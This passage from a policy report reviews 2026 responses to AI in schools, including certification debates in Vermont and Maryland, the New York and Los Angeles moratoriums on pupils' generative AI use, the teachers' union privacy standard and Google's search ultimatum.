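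Vermont's education officials also opposed certification, and their reasons are harder to dismiss. Blumberg (2026), for the state's Agency of Education, called certification "the wrong instrument". The agency (Vermont Agency of Education, 2026) told legislators that Vermont's schools had privacy agreements for 923 products, which would take one reviewer almost 18 years at a week each. It also warned that delays could keep disabled pupils from software they are legally entitled to, and that national vendors might skip a small state with its own rules. Its main objection was that a product's effect depends on how teachers use it, so a certificate would give "a false sense of assurance".

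Evidence from earlier software supports the agency's last point. Zearn had no effect in its Texas district until teachers had to use it three times a week, and a reviewer could not have learned that from the product alone. This is a reason to test a product together with a timetable and a lesson plan. But a central reviewer can still check things that don't depend on the teacher, such as whether a tutor gives wrong answers, hands over solutions or sends pupils' messages to a company that trains AI models on them.

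On cost, LeVasseur (2026) replied that technology companies already pay for several kinds of privacy and security certification. LeVasseur also has a stake in the bill, because the House version named Internet Safety Labs, which LeVasseur runs, as a possible contractor. The argument is probably right for large vendors, but a fee they barely notice could keep out a free tool from a small university team, as ASSISTments once was.

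Maryland's bill, S.B. 720, would have covered only AI tools. The education department would have evaluated and certified a priority list each year with help from Morgan State University or another university. The Maryland State Department of Education (2026) supported most of the bill but objected to this part because of the number of products, the pace of change and possible legal liability. Legislators accepted the department's alternative. Maryland General Assembly's *Amendments to Senate Bill 720* deleted certification and required the department to publish a rubric, a scoring guide that local school systems must use when they choose AI tools. The governor signed the bill on May 26. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed certification among the law's provisions in June, but that provision was only in the original bill.

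The savings were modest. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) estimated that the original bill would cost the state $1.05 million in its first year, including $350,000 a year to acquire and test AI systems. With the rubric instead, the department estimated a first-year cost of about $610,000, though other parts of the bill had also changed. The $3 million that Los Angeles paid AllHere would have covered that testing budget for more than eight years. Each Maryland district will now have to find someone who can apply the rubric, and several told the analysts they expected to hire AI specialists.

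The Utah Legislature's *Software in Education Amendments* (2026) directs the state board to study which software practices help pupils learn and to send its guidance to districts. Utah never proposed certification, and the law provides no money and doesn't make districts follow the guidance. It describes effective software partly as software that contributes to measurable progress "when used as intended", but only about 5% of pupils met that condition in the vendors' studies that Holt collected. The board would give districts much better advice if it also asked how many pupils use each product as intended.

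The industry's objections about volume and delay are strong against certifying all 923 products in Vermont, but much weaker against checking the few AI tutors that talk directly to large numbers of pupils. A state could review those tutors for accuracy, safeguards and privacy, and repeat the checks when the model changes. It could let schools keep using a tutor during a review unless there is a serious problem.

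Most districts and some states are too small to test on their own whether pupils learn from an AI tutor. Vermont has 44 school districts and supervisory unions with privacy agreements, and it would struggle to find 200 schools for a lottery. It already belongs to a group of 28 state alliances that use a common privacy contract, because vendors take a large group of buyers more seriously than a small one. States could pool their pilots in the same way. If 20 districts that already planned to try the same tutor each entered ten schools in one lottery and gave the same test at the end, they would have roughly the trial they need. Half the schools would have to wait a year for the tutor, which some superintendents would find hard to explain to parents.

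## Which past failures do the new rules for AI in schools address?

inBloom shut down because parents stopped trusting the people who handled their children's data, and most of the new rules address that problem. Some of the rules also make it easier for a district to leave a vendor. Hardly any require a vendor to show that pupils learn more with its product.

### New York City's one-year pause

New York City published draft AI guidance for its schools in March 2026, which rated uses of AI by traffic-light colours. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, almost all uses by pupils got a yellow light, which left the decision to individual teachers. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, overstates the case in claiming that the guidance "restricted nothing", since it barred teachers from grading with AI, but it did leave pupils'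 use mostly open.

Many parents wanted the city to stop altogether. Haimson, who had led the New York campaign against inBloom, argued in a petition to the mayor, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, that the technology could undermine pupils' privacy, creativity and critical thinking. Protesters took the petition to City Hall in April with more than 2,200 signatures, Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. In June, 29 of the 51 city council members asked for an immediate pause, according to ArcaMax. The schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district stopped buying software over the summer.

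The city announced a much stricter policy on September 2 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). For the 2026–27 school year, pupils from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade can't use generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. The pause covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. The city exempted assistive technology for disabled pupils, tools for children learning English, and career courses such as computer science. It banned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, in every grade. Teachers can still plan lessons with AI.

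The pause also applies to software that schools had already bought. The mayor said the city would withdraw more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). The programs include Amira, the reading tutor that listens to children, and products from the publisher HMH. If a vendor can't switch the AI off, schools lose the whole program. Council member Lincoln Restler recalled dozens of complaints about children "talking into AI programs to learn how to read" in a school where neither the principal nor the teachers wanted them.

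San Diego's board bought an AI grading tool without realizing it, and New York had a similar problem on a larger scale. Chalkbeat reported that New York officials admitted in June that they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. The mayor said in September that the city had listed the programs it would discontinue. Making that list may be the most useful part of the policy, because a district can't check a vendor's AI without knowing it's there.

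New York City high schools can apply to join five pilots, with at most 50,000 pupils in total and five classes per school. A pupil can join only one pilot. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives the expected weekly use of each tool. This is 15 minutes for Quill, which covers reading and writing, 20 minutes for Edia, which covers mathematics, and 20 to 40 minutes for Brisk Teaching, which runs activities that teachers create. Playlab, which teachers use to build small AI tools for an assignment, is expected to take 45 minutes a week, with two assignments a term. Intel's project course takes one period a week.

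Edia seems close to an AI tutor because it coaches pupils step by step and prompts them to explain their reasoning, although the mayor said that none of these tools is a chatbot. The city allows Edia only in class. That makes supervision easier but rules out homework, which is what pupils used ASSISTments for.

### Los Angeles stops AI for every pupil

Los Angeles went further on the same day. Its school district now blocks generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive.

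School board members learned about the halt at a committee meeting. Blume (2026) reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* that senior administrators had imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of a June board vote to limit screen time. Board member Nick Melvoin didn't object to the halt but was somewhat uncomfortable that it hadn't come from the board. Parents who had come to demand a moratorium had to rewrite their speeches at the podium. The district got into trouble with Ed partly because a few senior people moved faster than anyone could check them. The halt was a cautious decision and much easier to undo, but the board again had little say in it.

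Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the district uses a web filter called Lightspeed to stop pupils from opening any site or app that the filter classes as an AI tool. The block also applies on personal devices if pupils sign in with their district account, but otherwise the district can't control what they use at home. Although the block partly addresses parents' worries about data, Lightspeed also collects more data about their children. It records pupils' app use "to the second", and the district plans to show those records to parents and teachers.

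Both cities have reversed a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York followed in January 2023. By May 2023 New York's chancellor wanted to "embrace" it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy. A reversal would be harder now because parents are organised. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board were lining up to sign a pledge for a three-year moratorium. The campaign group Fairplay wants a five-year national moratorium, according to its *Welcoming LA Schools' Ban on Student GenAI Use on School Devices* (2026).

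### Are the pauses justified?

The mayor's main argument was that he had not yet seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle-school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. This is a fair summary of the American evidence. The best result for roughly this age group came from a trial in Sierra Leone that Google ran on its own product. But the mayor's standard would also exclude most of what schools already use, since few school products have been tested in independent trials.

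A pause may also give districts some bargaining power. Kelly Clancy, who leads the New York group Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Vendors have good reason to listen to a customer with nearly 600,000 pupils. South Korea's experience also supports the pauses, because testing the textbooks for a year before launch would have cost far less than preparing every school for textbooks that few pupils opened.

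Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, doubts that a district can switch off generative AI. He told Klein that it is "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software, where it helps with layouts in Canva and PowerPoint, translates for children learning English, and reads text aloud. Lee also expects cases that the policy's writers didn't foresee. Clancy called this "a lazy argument" for not trying. She has a point, since a district can block essay-writing chatbots without deciding whether predictive text counts as AI. But teachers will need someone to ask about unforeseen cases, and New York announced its policy only eight days before school started.

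New York's exemptions for disabled pupils are broad on paper. Schools must still provide any technology listed in a child's individualized education plan or "504 plan", the two legal documents that set out support for disabled pupils. The mayor's adviser gave the example of a pupil with severe cerebral palsy who types by moving their eyes. For families learning English, the city has its own translation app. The exemptions are weakest for children who had been relying on a read-aloud tool but have no plan yet, perhaps because nobody has diagnosed their dyslexia. Teachers can raise these cases with the school's coordinator, but that takes time and depends on the teacher noticing the problem.

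Neither city can do much about AI at home. When a reporter raised this, Samuels replied that schools had been dealing with it for years and would keep supporting teachers. In the Turkish trial, most of the harm came from the ordinary chatbot without safeguards, the kind a pupil can open on a phone. So the pauses may remove some of the safer tools from school while leaving the riskier ones at home. Losing the school tools would matter more if pupils given a school tutor switched to it, but usage figures from Tennessee suggest that many wouldn't.

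### A privacy standard that districts can enforce

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members, has tried to change vendors' contracts instead. Its *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* contains ten principles (National Academy for AI Instruction, 2026). Microsoft signed the standard on September 7, 2026, and the union announced in November that Anthropic had signed too (AFT, 2026).

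| Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | The company can't train models on pupils' or teachers' data, even with names removed, except for safety and security tools |
| 2. Minimal data | It collects only what the product strictly needs; no voiceprints or keystroke logging without the district's written approval |
| 3. The customer owns its data | No sale or advertising; the company deletes data within 180 days once the district starts the process |
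| 4. Human oversight | It publishes known limitations, lets districts switch products off by grade or age, and offers no companion features |
| 5. Accountability | It holds or pursues outside security certificates and reports breaches within 72 hours |
| 6. Security | Staff with access need a second proof of identity; outsiders test the defences yearly |
| 7. Openness with families | It publishes a plain-language guide and answers to common questions |
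| 8. Equity and accessibility | It builds in tools such as captions and funds an independent study of how products perform for different groups |
| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Districts get notice of and control over major new features, and can export their data free |
| 10. Long-term responsibility | The bans on training with and selling pupils' data outlast the contract |

A district gets the protections only if it asks the company, which must make them available within 90 days of signing, or by December 6, 2026 in Microsoft's case. The district and the company then write them into the district's existing licence or privacy agreement. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reported that the standards would apply to existing Microsoft contracts from November 1, but the agreement itself makes them available "upon request".

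Once a district's contract includes the terms, the district can sue for damages, ask a court to stop a harmful practice, or end the contract if the company doesn't fix a serious breach. The union has weaker powers. It can expel a company from the standard and announce that publicly, but only after consulting the company and giving it reasonable time to fix the problem. There are no fixed fines. A company can also leave the standard with 60 days' notice, though it must still honor its contracts with districts.

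The security rules closely address the weaknesses in the PowerSchool theft. The standard requires the second login check that PowerSchool's portal lacked and makes the company responsible for its subcontractors. It also requires the company to keep access logs for at least 180 days, which would have preserved a record of the first visits with the stolen login, about four months before the theft. But PowerSchool missed reporting deadlines in its own contracts that were similar to the standard's. Without a fixed penalty, a district has to prove its losses or threaten to leave, and leaving is hard when the whole school runs on the product.

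The standard has an important gap for AI tutors. It covers only educational products that a school uses under an agreement with a company that signed the standard. A district using Khanmigo has its agreement with Khan Academy, even when the text goes to a model from Anthropic or Microsoft. Read literally, the standard wouldn't cover that tutor unless Khan Academy signed. It also excludes general-purpose products such as search engines and office software, even if schools use them every day.

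Sparks points to another weakness. Companies can use "telemetry", technical data with identities removed, to improve their products, though not to train generative models. Research suggests that AI can sometimes identify people by combining scraps of anonymous text. The AFT also depends on industry money for its academy, which it set up through a $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it has to police some of its own funders. The terms are public, so outsiders can at least check them.

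Technology companies had made similar promises in the Student Privacy Pledge of 2014. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and the Software and Information Industry Association launched it in the months after inBloom closed. Companies that signed promised not to sell pupils' data or use it to target adverts. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception, but the pledge gave districts no contractual rights. Illuminate Education had signed it. In 2022, after hackers stole millions of pupils' records from Illuminate, the think tank removed the company from the list of signatories, but this did not help the affected pupils.

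Companies also join the new standard voluntarily, but a district can now make the promise part of its own contract and go to court over it. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law", according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026).

### What happens when the supplier refuses

A district's right to switch AI off has little effect if the supplier won't sell the product without it. On November 3, ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported that pupils using Google's school software would lose access to its search engine unless their schools also gave them its AI tools. The change starts in January, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026). Google says it can't take AI out of its search products.

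Los Angeles had already disabled Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of search, on pupils' devices. *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported that in November it also used another company's app to block AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles board's AI committee, accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reported that some districts were considering dropping Google entirely unless it gave them a permanent way around the AI features.

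Parents from eight states sued Google on December 1 in a federal court in Texas. They want the court to order Google to remove Gemini, its AI, from its school products, and are not asking for money. ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reported that three Democratic members of Congress, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, had also asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In their letter, they accuse Google of using its search dominance to get ahead of other companies that sell AI tutoring, by "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom". Google replied that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and would review the lawsuit's claims.

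The letter is about Guided Learning, the tutor tested in the Sierra Leone trial, which has better evidence than most products. But teachers led the lessons in that trial, so the results don't support giving the tutor to every pupil by default, let alone making search depend on it.

Google does have a case. It offers schools a choice, and nobody is entitled to a version of a search engine that the company doesn't want to maintain. Schools can switch search engines fairly easily, but replacing everything else they get from Google would be harder. Chromebooks are in about 80% of American classrooms, and many schools run their assignments and documents on Google's software. A district that dropped all of it would have to buy laptops, move years of files and retrain its teachers.

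That dependence grew over many years through purchases that were each cheap and sensible, and no single contract clause would have prevented it. In Denmark, Google changed its terms after the data protection agency ordered 53 municipalities to bring their use of Google's products into line with the law. Two American districts haven't yet won a similar concession on their own. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, told the board that the district isn't bound to Google's products. The implied threat to leave would be more convincing if a few schools had already tried working without them.

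### State, English and European rules

Some American states require districts to have an AI policy. Tennessee passed such a law in 2024, and Ohio gave its districts until July 1, 2026 to adopt a policy. These laws mostly let districts decide what goes in the policy. New York's March guidance would probably have satisfied such a law, even though parents found it far too weak. In September, Washington, DC's education agency released a model policy for schools to adapt (OSSE, 2026). It doesn't require schools to have an AI policy, and it covers only staff.

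Requiring schools to have a policy is still better than requiring nothing, because parents then have a document they can challenge. In New York, the bad draft gave them something specific to oppose. Oklahoma and Maryland go further. Oklahoma's law gives parents the right to opt out, and Maryland's scoring guide gives districts a way to choose AI tools.

England's Department for Education sets standards for the products themselves. It published safety expectations for generative AI in schools in January 2025 and expanded them into a longer set of standards a year later. They cover areas including filtering, monitoring, security and privacy, and the 2026 version added cognitive development, mental health and manipulation. The standards on cognitive development come closer to addressing the problem in the Turkish trial than most American rules do, because a tutor can be private and secure and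 still do a pupil's thinking. But meeting the standards doesn't show that a product helps pupils learn.

The English government also plans to have AI tutoring tools ready for schools by the end of 2027, and has said that up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year could benefit. It announced this in January 2026, allowing about 23 months, slightly longer than South Korea allowed for its textbooks. England plans to develop the tools with teachers and offer them to schools, whereas South Korea at first made its textbooks compulsory, so a disappointing AI tutor should do less damage in England.

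The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is used to decide admissions, grade learning, assign pupils to a level or detect cheating. These uses could include a tutor that evaluates a pupil's progress and steers the next lesson, but may not include one that only explains fractions. Companies selling high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Those duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses like these, so vendors may not have met them yet.

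### Will New York find out whether pupils learn?

New York's mayor has announced that the city will check software for evidence of "instructional impact," among other things. But the existing review covers only privacy and security, and the school system says it is still building the capacity to judge whether a tool helps students learn. The coalition of parents and teachers that campaigned for the moratorium has complained that the policy lacks metrics for evaluating tools.

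The five pilots could supply some of the missing evidence. At 20 minutes a week for 36 weeks, a pupil would spend 12 hours on Edia. If pupils learned as much per hour as they did with Khan Academy in the study of pupils who changed classrooms, they would gain about 0.06 standard deviations. At the rate found for Gemini in Sierra Leone, they would gain about 0.2. A trial that assigned individual pupils by lottery would need around 5,000 of them to detect the smaller gain reliably, and the pilots have room for ten times that many.

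The city reviews schools' applications case by case and hasn't announced a lottery. It is developing "a limited evaluation plan", but schools that apply will tend to have keen teachers, so comparing their results with other schools' could easily mislead. An advisory group of parents, teachers, pupils and experts must make its recommendations in April 2027, before most pupils sit their end-of-year exams. By then the city should know whether teachers like the tools and how often pupils use them, which is roughly what Los Angeles knew about its iPads after a year.

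A bigger gap is that all the pilots are in high schools, so the city will have no new results from its own classrooms about younger children when it decides whether to extend the pause for them. It could run a small randomised trial in a few middle schools, with parents' consent, but that would require an exception to its own moratorium. Los Angeles will have even less evidence of its own, since none of its pupils can use generative AI on district devices. Both cities may have to rely on research from elsewhere. In June, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Congress's auditors to study the subject because early results were mixed.

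A district can decline a product without a trial, and while the pauses last, vendors can pay for independent research in places that still allow AI. But if the pauses end because the year is up, or continue because parents are still angry, the decision will have little to do with whether students learn from the software.

| Rule | Pupils learn little | Pupils don't use it | Families lose trust | The contract or company fails |
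|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's pause and pilots | Promised in reviews, but not yet checked | Sets expected weekly use in the pilots | Addresses it directly | Vendor reviews help a little |
| Los Angeles's halt | Left open; produces no evidence | Left open | Addresses it, though families had no notice | Left open |
| Teachers' union standard | Left open | Left open | Limits data use and requires plain explanations | Helps districts leave; doesn't cover bankruptcy |
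| State laws requiring AI policies | Depends on the district | Depends on the district | Gives parents a policy to challenge | Depends on the district |
| England's product standards | Partly, through standards on pupils' thinking | Left open | Covers safety and privacy | Mostly left open |
| EU AI Act | Requires accuracy in high-risk systems, not learning gains | Left open | Bans emotion inference and requires oversight of high-risk systems | Mostly left open |
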